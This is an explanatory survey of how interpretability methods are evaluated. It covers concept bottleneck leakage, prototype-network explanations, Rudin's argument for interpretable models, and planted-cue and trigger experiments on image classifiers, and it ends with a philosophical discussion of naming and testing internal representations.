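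A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts explicitly, so users don't have to search for them. To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, one part of the model gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list, such as "yellow belly" or "pointed beak". Another part predicts the species from these scores alone. Training usually requires pictures with labels for every concept. A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the species changes.

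The weakness of this design is leakage, which occurs when the scores carry information that the concepts don't contain. Suppose the only concept is "has a light pixel", and the task is to say whether the light pixel is on the left or the right. The concept is true of both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it can't tell them apart. But the model can learn to give the first picture a score of 0.9 and the second 0.8, and to answer "left" whenever the score is above 0.85. Both scores correctly indicate a light pixel, and every answer is right, but the decision doesn't depend on whether there is one.

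*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for a concept by comparing its predicted score c with its true value c*:

leakage = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct label y, and I(c, y) is how much knowing c reduces that uncertainty. If the two pictures are equally common, the score removes all the uncertainty and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

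*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. In this example, the model reaches 100 percent, while the true concept allows at most 50 percent. Leakage also makes corrections reduce accuracy. If a user replaces both scores with the true value of 1, the model answers "left" for both pictures and its accuracy drops to 50 percent.

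Measured leakage is usually smaller than in this extreme case, but it varies with the design. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), average leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of the concepts, so low leakage is not evidence that a decision goes through the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a design whose final step uses continuous concept activations.

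*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to 0 or 1. In the example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the leak but leaves the model unable to do the task. The loss of accuracy can be much smaller on bird photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) gives examples of 0.58 percentage points when each species had one set of concept labels, and 5.11 points when each photograph had its own. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that forcing a model to use only the bottleneck can substantially reduce its accuracy. Adding more concepts may help, but someone has to know which ones are missing.

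### Attributes the bird does not have

Accurate concept scores also don't show which concepts the final step uses. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a standard bottleneck and for a new design, CCW-Net. CCW-Net keeps the early layers of an existing network and adds a slot for each concept. The slot's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present. A new final layer computes the output from the slots alone, and a slot of length zero adds nothing.

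They used CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes. For each test photograph, they set one concept at a time to "absent" and recorded how far the output moved. If d₁, d₂ and so on are these distances, then

share of concept j = dⱼ / (d₁ + d₂ + …)

Suppose a bird has a yellow belly and a pointed beak but no crest, and setting these three concepts to absent changes the output by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The two concepts that are present then account for 90 percent of the total effect. On average, present concepts accounted for 91.3 percent of the effect in CCW-Net and 41.6 percent in the standard bottleneck. Both models predicted the concepts accurately, at 99.6 and 97.7 percent respectively.

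When a photograph shows no crest, the crest's score may still be 0.03, so setting it to 0 can change the output. A test photograph has only about 7 of the 112 attributes, so the small scores of the other 105 or so can add up. CCW-Net shrinks small values, turning 0.1 into about 0.01, which probably explains part of its advantage.

Rountree and colleagues present the bird experiment as a comparison of designs, because they trained neither model with the extra losses they developed to align concepts with outputs. But they weighted the concept labels at 1 when training CCW-Net and 0.01 when training the bottleneck, so the design may not explain the whole difference. CCW-Net's underlying network had already seen about 80 percent of the test photographs during earlier training. The attribute labels also describe species rather than individual photographs, so a network could recognise a cardinal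 and then report a crest that isn't visible.

The measure also misses legitimate reasons that depend on a concept being absent. For example, a missing crest is good evidence that a bird is not a cardinal, and the absence of a spaniel's snout helps a network recognise an Irish setter. Detecting that a model relies on a missing crest would require adding one, but this test only removes concepts.

The extra losses mattered more in a simulated aircraft task with four concepts, such as "climb" and "dive". One loss penalises any effect of absent concepts, and another requires the separate contributions of the present concepts to add up to the correct output. On a related measure that swaps one concept for its opposite, the losses raised the share of the effect carried by the present concepts from 88.1 to 94.5 percent. When Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to a model of the same size,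 the placebo carried 98.2 percent of the effect without the losses and 28.2 percent with them. A concept can therefore carry much of the effect even if its name has nothing to do with the task. In a larger version of the model, adding 10 percent noise to the concept labels lowered the present concepts' share from 97.3 to 71.6 percent, while concept accuracy barely changed.

### Two penguins with one explanation

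Prototype networks don't need a list of concepts. They learn prototypes, which are small parts of training pictures, and classify a new picture by how closely its parts resemble them. The usual explanation shows the prototypes with the highest similarity, suggesting, for example, that the network classified a bird as a royal penguin because its beak looks like one in a training picture.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that two pictures can have the same explanation but different labels. In its example, a network uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. Each species' score is a weighted sum of the picture's similarities to the prototypes, with different weights for each species.

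| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Similarity, picture 1 | Similarity, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Picture 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network labels it a royal penguin. Picture 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network labels it an emperor penguin. The strongest prototype in both pictures is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that shows only this prototype is the same for both.

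Soria and colleagues therefore look for a sufficient condition on the similarities, called an abductive latent explanation. In the simplest version, they list the strongest prototypes in order, so no other similarity can exceed the last one listed, and then work out the worst case for the predicted label. If picture 1's explanation lists only the royal beak, the other four similarities could be anything up to 8, and the emperor penguin could win. If it also lists the neck patch at 3, the rest can be at most 3. In the worst case, the royal penguin then scores 95 and the emperor penguin 81, so these two prototypes guarantee the label.

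Real networks needed far more prototypes to guarantee a label. Soria and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets, starting with 10 prototypes per class. The ten strongest prototypes were usually not enough, except for handwritten digits. On average, a guarantee required 25 prototypes for cars, 78 for cats and dogs, and 239 for birds. A method that also uses the distances between prototypes gave shorter explanations for some small images, but for birds it needed more than 10,000 pairs of a prototype and an image location.

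Soria and colleagues conclude that the guaranteed explanations are too long for people to use, which weakens the claim that these networks are interpretable. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones, so a long explanation might be a sign of error. The prototypes also have no names. "Royal beak" is a label added to make the example readable, and the similarity to a picture of a beak could come from the beak's colour, shape or both.

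### Three rules or 130 factors

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can understand from the start. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

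Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found these rules by minimising

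share of wrong predictions + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that such simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Understanding the results led to larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data.

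Rudin acknowledges that these models have drawbacks. Finding the best small set of rules is computationally hard. Experts must define "interpretable" for each field, and many organisations have no one who can do this. Companies also earn money from secret models and would earn less from three published rules. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes are serious, and suggests banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

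The argument is strongest for tabular data, where columns such as "age" and "earlier offences" already have a meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains for images and that interpretability is harder to define there. A concept bottleneck still needs an ordinary neural network to detect "yellow belly" from pixels, and that network might respond to yellow leaves behind the bird. For complex problems, Rudin suggests reasoning from similar cases, as prototype networks do, but the penguin example shows that this can mislead too.

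### A new model explains itself

An interpretable model also can't explain a different model that is already in use. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, which journalists had imitated with a simple formula that included race. They concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the formula could match many of the predictions even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

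The same thing can happen with the two-pixel models. If every available picture has a black right-hand pixel, a transparent model that uses brightness will match Model B's decisions perfectly but give the wrong reason for them. Likewise, a hospital that wants to know why its current classifier missed a case of pneumonia can't find out by training a concept bottleneck on the same X-rays.

CCW-Net is a partial exception, because it keeps most of the existing network. But it replaces the last step, and its explanations describe the new step. In a car-racing game, Rountree and colleagues compared its steering, throttle and brake commands with recorded ones. CCW-Net copied the driver it was meant to explain less closely than an earlier wrapper did, with a mean squared error of 0.042 against 0.0015, but the earlier wrapper's concepts had much less to do with its output. Both versions could complete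 the track.

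## Do these methods find the right property when it is known?

Explanations are easier to check when researchers choose in advance what a network will use. They can plant a cue in the training pictures, such as a written word or a coloured patch, train a network until it depends on the cue, and see whether an explanation method finds it. Clark and colleagues did this with watermarks.

### Cabs, cucumbers and captions

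Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which measures how a label's score responds to a concept vector, and tested it on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The noise level p was the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit" on a photograph of a cab, replaced the correct one. At p = 0, every word was correct. Kim and colleagues trained four networks at different noise levels.

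To estimate whether each network used the photograph or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant the network used the photograph, and a drop meant it had depended on the caption. They then built one concept vector from pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks used the photograph more than the caption, and TCAV gave the photograph the higher score. For cucumbers, the balance varied across the networks, and both accuracy without captions and TCAV's score for the photograph rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matches the truth, but they show this in graphs for two classes and don't calculate an error.

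The ground truth is also only approximate here. At p = 0, the caption and the photograph both always indicate the right label, so a network could learn to use both. That network would still classify photographs well without captions, but it might follow the caption whenever the caption and photograph disagreed.

Kim and colleagues then showed 50 people saliency maps for the networks with p = 0 and p = 1 and asked them to rate the importance of the photograph and of the caption on ten-point scales. The maps came from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Participants identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference or rated the wrong one higher. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as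 when right.

The location objection can't explain this failure, because the caption has its own place at the bottom of the picture, so a map that correctly showed where the evidence was would have been enough. But Kim and colleagues read the TCAV scores themselves instead of giving them to participants, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

### A hospital tag that nobody suspects

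Participants in that study knew that they had to compare the caption with the photograph. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also reveal a cue that the user does not suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to new pictures and measured

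P(label is the cue's class after adding the cue | label was another class before)

A network counted as flawed if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The known answer is more certain here than in the caption experiment because it comes from intervening on the input.

Each saliency map's score is its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. Identical maps score 1. The table shows the results for dog photographs with a tag.

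| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. The gap was wider on hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients), but false alarms were still common. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with watermarks. The plain gradient, which had passed the earlier tests with random weights, did no better here than the other methods.

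A user who doesn't know about the tag may have only pictures without it. On ordinary hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps of flawed and normal networks was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. By Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, this similarity is weak, so the maps differed. But a user rarely has a normal network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. For the blurred background, every method performed poorly even on pictures that contained the blur.

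TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It missed the blur even when the user tested for it. When the user tested only other concepts, such as medical ones, the scores for flawed and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV can therefore confirm that a network uses a visible cue the user already suspects, but it doesn't alert the user to cues they haven't thought to test.

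### Would you recommend this network?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 ("definitely not" recommended) to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group about possible false cues but not the other. Some participants saw saliency maps and some saw TCAV scores. Others saw the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table shows median ratings.

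| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown, but their table shows a small effect. Among people who did not know about the cues, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the flawed network one point below the normal one, while the control group rated both the same. The explanations made these users more cautious, but their median rating of 3 was still too high to keep the flawed network out of use.

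*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may work.

### Forks that look like cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers that make a network give an absurd label. After they changed the labels of a small share of its training pictures, a ResNet50 network tended to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. Of the 12 triggers they planted, four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, and four were ordinary objects, such as the fork. The other four were styles applied to the whole picture. For example, a photograph repainted with elephant skin was labeled "ice cream". The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of new pictures, and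 the objects on 31 to 43 percent.

In the first test, Casper and colleagues tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch and measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's position. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the network's score changes. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, yet it did better than integrated gradients and other methods that use gradients from every layer. However, patches suit occlusion well, and Casper and colleagues note that it has trouble with very small features, large features and combinations of features.

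The second test was harder because the user had no pictures with the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that use the trained network to construct pictures, either to produce the wrong label or to activate chosen neurons. For each method, 100 people used the resulting pictures to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. People chose correctly no more than 50 percent of the time overall with any method. The best methods used an image generator to make patches that fool the network, or searched for natural pictures that the network represents similarly to those patches.

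Two of the failures are directly relevant to model-centric methods. Visualising the ten inner neurons that most increased the wrong label's score helped people less than visualising the neuron for the label itself. Casper and colleagues think the network probably recognises a trigger through many neurons at once, and that visualising single neurons adds distracting details. No method helped people find the styles, although the elephant-skin style caused the wrong label every time. Styles are the triggers most like texture, since they have no location. Several of the methods produce only small patches, which may partly explain why they missed the styles.

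### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that identifies the right property should help people predict what the network will do with a new picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's labels and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's labels for seven new pictures without maps. Colin and colleagues compared the accuracy of participants who had trained with and without maps. Fel and colleagues later used the same three tasks to test CRAFT.

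In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the third session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1 percent of its answers, compared with 62.9 percent for people who had seen no maps. Another group saw maps that highlighted conspicuous parts of the picture and were made without the network. This group did slightly worse than people without maps, so the benefit of the Grad-CAM maps came from information about the network and not just from closer attention.

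The second task used leaves from two plant families with outlines too similar to tell apart, so people had to notice finer details such as veins. Three of the six methods helped significantly, by 11 to 13 percent. In the third task, the network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and none of the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps failed with foxes. The highlighted regions looked very similar for the two kinds of fox, and across methods and tasks, the maps helped less when these regions were more alike. The fox maps were no more complex than those for the other tasks, and no less faithful on a standard test that deletes the highlighted pixels. They conclude that a map can show people that they should look at the ears, but that people also need to know which property of the ears matters.

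This is the location objection in measurable form, and it fits the results well. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how much people already knew. If a missing property were the whole problem, CRAFT should have helped with the foxes, because it separates properties. Instead, it made people worse at predicting the network's answers. Its parts may have been the wrong ones, or people may not have been able to tell them apart by looking at examples.

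### Shortcuts of known strength

More recent tests vary how strongly a network depends on the planted cue. Rane and colleagues tested ICON, which divides a layer's variation among all the candidate properties at once, on simulated pictures of simple shapes. Only 15 of the 100 candidate properties affected what the network represented. The researchers determined each property's true effect by changing it in the simulator and measuring how much each layer changed.

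Many of the 85 irrelevant properties were correlated with a relevant one. When this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's importance scores for the irrelevant properties grew at least eightfold, while ICON's grew by at most a fifth. ICON's error in the second-to-last layer also stayed near 0.20 when the number of candidate properties grew from 5 to 100. With 100 candidates, the other seven methods had errors of 0.40 to 0.85.

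These are large advantages, but the test favours ICON in one respect, because it defines the right answer as a share of a layer's variation, which is what ICON estimates. For the final score, which is closest to the decision, a standard regression measure was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. Someone who only wants to know what the output depends on may not need ICON, which is more complicated.

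Rane and colleagues repeated the comparison on skin photographs. They took a network that had learned to use a microscope artefact and measured how much importance each method gave to a timestamp the network had never seen. Across the sets of test pictures, the timestamp appeared increasingly often with the artefact. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1 percent of the importance throughout. The usual concept vectors gave it between 0.5 and 11 percent, with large jumps between similar sets.

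*Hide and Seek* (2026) trains 11 classifiers with a coloured block in 0 to 100 percent of the pictures, using one colour for each class. As the block becomes more reliable, a classifier needs real properties less, so a good method should give them less importance. One method tested, a post-hoc concept bottleneck, fits a concept-based substitute to an existing classifier. When every training picture of faces had the block, the classifier's accuracy on pictures without it collapsed, but this method's importance scores for real concepts rose sharply.

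A simpler check is whether the concepts an explanation ranks highest are in the picture. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied this check to post-hoc concept bottleneck models that classify birds, and found that many of the top concepts were not in the pictures. For one picture of an American redstart, the most important concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. This casts doubt on the explanations but doesn't refute them, because a network can also use the absence of a property.

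### A planted circuit

Researchers can plant a whole computation in a language model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that study a model's internal workings. It includes a network trained to complete sentences about people like Mary and John using a known circuit. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a task. Each method ranked all the network's connections, and its score (AUROC) measured how well the ranking separated the connections in the circuit from the rest.

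The best method, which scored 0.81, was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what patching would do. Its simple form scored 0.73 to 0.78, and random rankings scored 0.44. Actually patching every connection scored 0.28, worse than random, even though attribution patching is meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran full patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it can miss joint effects because it tests each connection alone. Full patching was among the best methods on GPT-2, so this one planted circuit is a weak basis for ranking methods.

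A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find single variables, such as the continent of a city or the digit carried in an addition. The researchers patch the part of the state that a method selected and measure how often the model's answer changes as expected. The table shows these percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Method | Continent of a city | Position of the right option | Carried digit |
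|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole state | 53 | 46 | 35 |

DAS did best, as expected, because it learns its directions using the target variable and the same score used to evaluate it. Autoencoder features did worse than ordinary neurons, which don't require training a dictionary.

But nobody planted these variables. Mueller and colleagues assumed a model adds numbers the way children learn to at school, and looked for the carried digit. The low scores may mean the methods failed, or that the model doesn't carry digits. Only the first part of the benchmark has a fully known answer.

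*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition in which two non-linear extensions of DAS raised the score for the continent from 75 to 83 and 84. Only one of them was tested on the carried digit, and it scored 53, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain, as happened when Sutter and colleagues applied non-linear mappings to networks with random weights. A planted circuit would be a good check on new circuit-finding methods, but the competition's results don't include their scores on one.

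### What the experimenter still doesn't know

Planting a cue shows whether a network uses it, but not always which property of the cue the network uses. Suppose we take a set of black two-pixel pictures, turn the left pixel white in half of them, and want a model to output 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Model A, which responds to brightness, and model B, which responds to contrast, both do this perfectly. Adding the white pixel changes the output of both models, so the test used by Adebayo and colleagues would count both as relying on the cue. A method that highlighted the left pixel would be correct for both models, but it wouldn't show that one uses brightness and the other contrast.

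The same doubt applies to the hospital tag. A network could respond to the tag's letters, brightness or sharp edges, and a map that highlights the tag gets a perfect score in every case. To find out which property the network uses, an experimenter would have to vary the tag itself, for example by changing the letters while keeping the brightness the same.

Most planted cues also occupy one part of the image, which makes them easier to find than texture or shape. The methods did worst with the styles, which cover the whole image, and with the blur, which is limited to the background but hard to notice. Planted cues also tend to be unusually strong. Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn planted triggers very strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. A method that finds an obvious trigger may therefore still fail on a hospital's X-rays. If it misses one, it is unlikely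 to be reliable on subtler triggers of the same kind, though Casper and colleagues are more cautious about this inference because 12 triggers and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow test.

### Brain scans without a planted answer

When a network has learned properties by itself, researchers can test an explanation by checking a prediction that follows from it. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, while a linear probe also pointed to body mass index and other health-related properties. If ICON was right, the network should do much worse when sex gives no information about drinking. The researchers retrained it on a smaller selection of people in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3 percent. This supports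 ICON, although training on fewer people could have lowered accuracy by itself.

A second network estimated people's age from their scans. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age, but ICON gave both almost no importance. Between them, the methods ranked eight properties highly. For six of these, including sex, the researchers could assemble scans that differed from the training data in that property. The network's average error changed by less than 0.07 years in each case, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the output depended on each of the eight properties once age and the other seven were known. It depended slightly on three, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age, and showed no clear dependence on sex or employment status. Age and the 30 candidate properties left about 22 percent of the variation in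 the network's output unexplained. This part could come from a property missing from the list or from a listed one that the network encodes non-linearly, and ICON doesn't show which.

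## Does naming an internal state bring the problem of meaning back?

When ICON attributed a brain-scan network's output to a person's sex, the label "sex" came from the records of the people scanned. Many internal states have no such record. A sparse autoencoder's directions, for example, are identified only by number until a person or a language model names them. People also had to decide what the highlighted part of a heatmap meant, so naming internal states may bring back the same problem one step later.

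### The labelling argument

Spelled out, the argument against model-centric methods is this:

1. A direction in a layer's activations is a list of numbers and has no name of its own.
2. Someone therefore has to say what it stands for, usually after looking at example pictures.
3. The example pictures share several properties, so several names fit them.
4. A heatmap fails to identify the property for the same reason.
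5. So a named direction identifies the property no better than a heatmap does.

Directions have no names of their own, and the same is true of other kinds of explanation. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples. A counterfactual explanation might be that a slightly higher income would have got someone a loan. An adversarial example might be a picture altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network changes its answer. Both are changes to an input that alter the output. Browne and Swift say the two differ in semantics, or what the change means to people.

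Someone or something also has to choose the name. With TCAV, the user chooses it first, but the network receives only the example pictures. CLIP or a language model can choose the name instead, but it can also get it wrong. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) reviewed methods for finding concepts in hidden layers and concluded that our ability to identify them is severely limited.

The example pictures often fit several names, as the basketball jerseys did, but a different set of pictures can help distinguish between them. To tell whether the direction responds to jerseys or to printed numbers, a researcher can collect plain jerseys and numbered T-shirts and see which activate it.

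The comparison with heatmaps is the weak step in the argument. A semantic match test can also check a description of a heatmap on new pictures, so such descriptions are somewhat more testable than the argument implies. But a direction, unlike a heatmap, is part of the network's computation, so a researcher can increase it, erase it or copy it from another run and observe the output. A name for a direction therefore implies predictions about new pictures and about interventions, and either kind can turn out false.

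Naming an internal state still brings the problem of meaning back if nobody tests the name. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that many interpretability methods seem to assume that networks represent more than anyone has established, and that this makes their results "highly under-determined, unfalsifiable, and likely spurious".

### A name that can fail

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations obtained from AI models must make testable predictions, as other scientific explanations must. They compare untested explanations to "just-so stories" in evolutionary biology, where one can invent a use for any trait with enough effort.

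A good test needs evidence that one hypothesis predicts and its rival rules out. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water, a vital force was a possible explanation. He ruled it out by observing that lifeless particles moved in the same way.

Suppose a direction in an animal classifier is most active for zebras, pedestrian crossings and barcodes, and someone names it "stripes". All of these things are also black and white. The two names make different predictions:

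| Test | If the direction stands for stripes | If it stands for black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Show a cushion with brown and orange stripes | Active | Inactive |
| Show a black-and-white cow | Inactive | Active |
| Paint brown and orange stripes on a horse, then erase the direction | "Zebra" score falls | No change |

The first two tests concern what the direction encodes. The last also tests whether the network uses it for the label "zebra".

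Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given what we already know:

explanatory power = (P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E))

Explanatory power runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the hypothesis has no bearing on the evidence. Suppose "stripes" and "black and white" are the only candidates and equally likely at first. If the direction stands for stripes, the cushion has a 95 percent chance of activating it, and if it stands for black and white, a 5 percent chance. The probability of "stripes" then rises to 0.95 if the cushion activates the direction and falls to 0.05 if it doesn't, so the explanatory power of "stripes" is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. Another zebra photograph has a 95 percent chance of activating the direction under either name, so the probability stays at 0.5 whether or not it does, and the explanatory power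 is 0. Collecting more of the pictures that suggested the name therefore doesn't test it.

Even if a name passed these tests, "parallel edges" and "a regular repeating pattern" would still be possible names. A test can only compare a name with alternatives that someone has thought of, which is all Boge and Mosig require. The painted horse image must also differ from the original only in the property being tested.

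### Tumours, bright pixels and caffeine

Boge and Mosig discuss a network that classified tissue images by whether they contained a tumour. Its activation maps highlighted coherent regions, which suggested that it had learned to recognise cancerous cells. But it might have responded to something simpler, such as bright pixels. Looking at the image again could not settle this, so the researchers examined the tissue itself, marking the tumour regions with the help of a standard stain. These regions were consistent with the maps.

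This is better evidence than a plausible map, but it mainly confirms a location. The network could be responding to the size of the cells, their density or something else that tumour regions have in common. If the tumour regions were also brighter, the stain would not rule out brightness either.

In a related case, a heatmap for a subtype of cancer highlighted mucus-rich tissue, which doctors already associated with that subtype. Boge and Mosig point out that this prediction could not be a test, because the researchers had used the same medical knowledge to interpret the heatmap.

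A third case comes closer to identifying a property. Pharmacologists trained random forests to predict whether a compound acts on one target in the body or two. For several compounds that act on two, SHAP-like scores highlighted the atoms that make up caffeine. If the models used caffeine as a sign of two targets, they should misclassify compounds that contain caffeine but act on only one. They misclassified almost all such compounds, though there were few. A model that had learned what makes a compound act on two targets probably would not make these errors.

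Nobody had to look inside those models. Boge and Mosig also describe physicists who found that removing the information about certain physical quantities from a network's data ruined its performance, while adding the same quantities explicitly hardly helped. This suggested that the network was already deriving the quantities from its data, but it didn't show how. So methods that aren't model-centric can also produce testable names. Model-centric methods add another kind of test, in which the researcher changes the internal state that the name is supposed to describe.

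### Properties without a word

A name is harder to test when there is no word for the property. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts but thinks they develop stand-ins for them. These parts of the network give it abilities like those people get from concepts, but they fail in some circumstances.

Boge starts from a modest account of concepts. To have the concept of red, one also needs concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can go with either colour. A parrot called Alex was a candidate for having such concepts, because he could tell whether two unfamiliar objects were the same in colour or in shape. A model that uses a stand-in for "red" might do as well on ordinary photographs as one that has the concept, but make mistakes on other inputs.

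Suppose we change the two-pixel example slightly, so that a neuron computes p1 + 0.9p2. It ranks most pictures correctly by brightness, so the label "brightness" would pass many tests. But the neuron outputs 0.95 for the picture (0.95, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1), although the second picture is brighter. No everyday word describes exactly what the neuron computes, though "brightness" comes close.

The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of people around it. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed by using a cue that doesn't generalise. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a feature that does generalise but that nobody has a concept for. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, shows why this matters. In a 2020 competition it matched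 the accuracy of laboratory measurements in two thirds of cases, but it did not explain why proteins fold as they do.

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, finds signs of such features in image classifiers. In a well-known adversarial example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that people can't see. Buckner reviews research suggesting that networks may detect features in these pictures that are useful for prediction but that people can't make sense of, whereas the usual view was that the network had simply made a mistake. If so, it is an open question whether such a feature belongs to the world or is an artefact of how networks process data.

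Properties without names are a bigger problem for approaches that begin with a list of words, since no list can contain them. A model-centric method can still find the direction that represents such a property, show that the output depends on it and predict when it will be active. This answers the question of what drives the decision, although a doctor could not discuss the answer with a patient. The danger is that people will label the property with the nearest familiar word and then forget that the label is only approximate.

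### Which property, if several descriptions fit?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner connects these cases with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the evidence so far, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

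The available pictures can also fail to settle which description of an internal state is right. If they all have a black right-hand pixel, "brightness" and "value of the left pixel" fit the first hidden neuron of the two-pixel models equally well. The picture (0, 1) separates the two descriptions, because the neuron outputs 1 although the left pixel is 0. When two descriptions disagree about a possible picture, there is a fact about which one is right, even if nobody has tried that picture.

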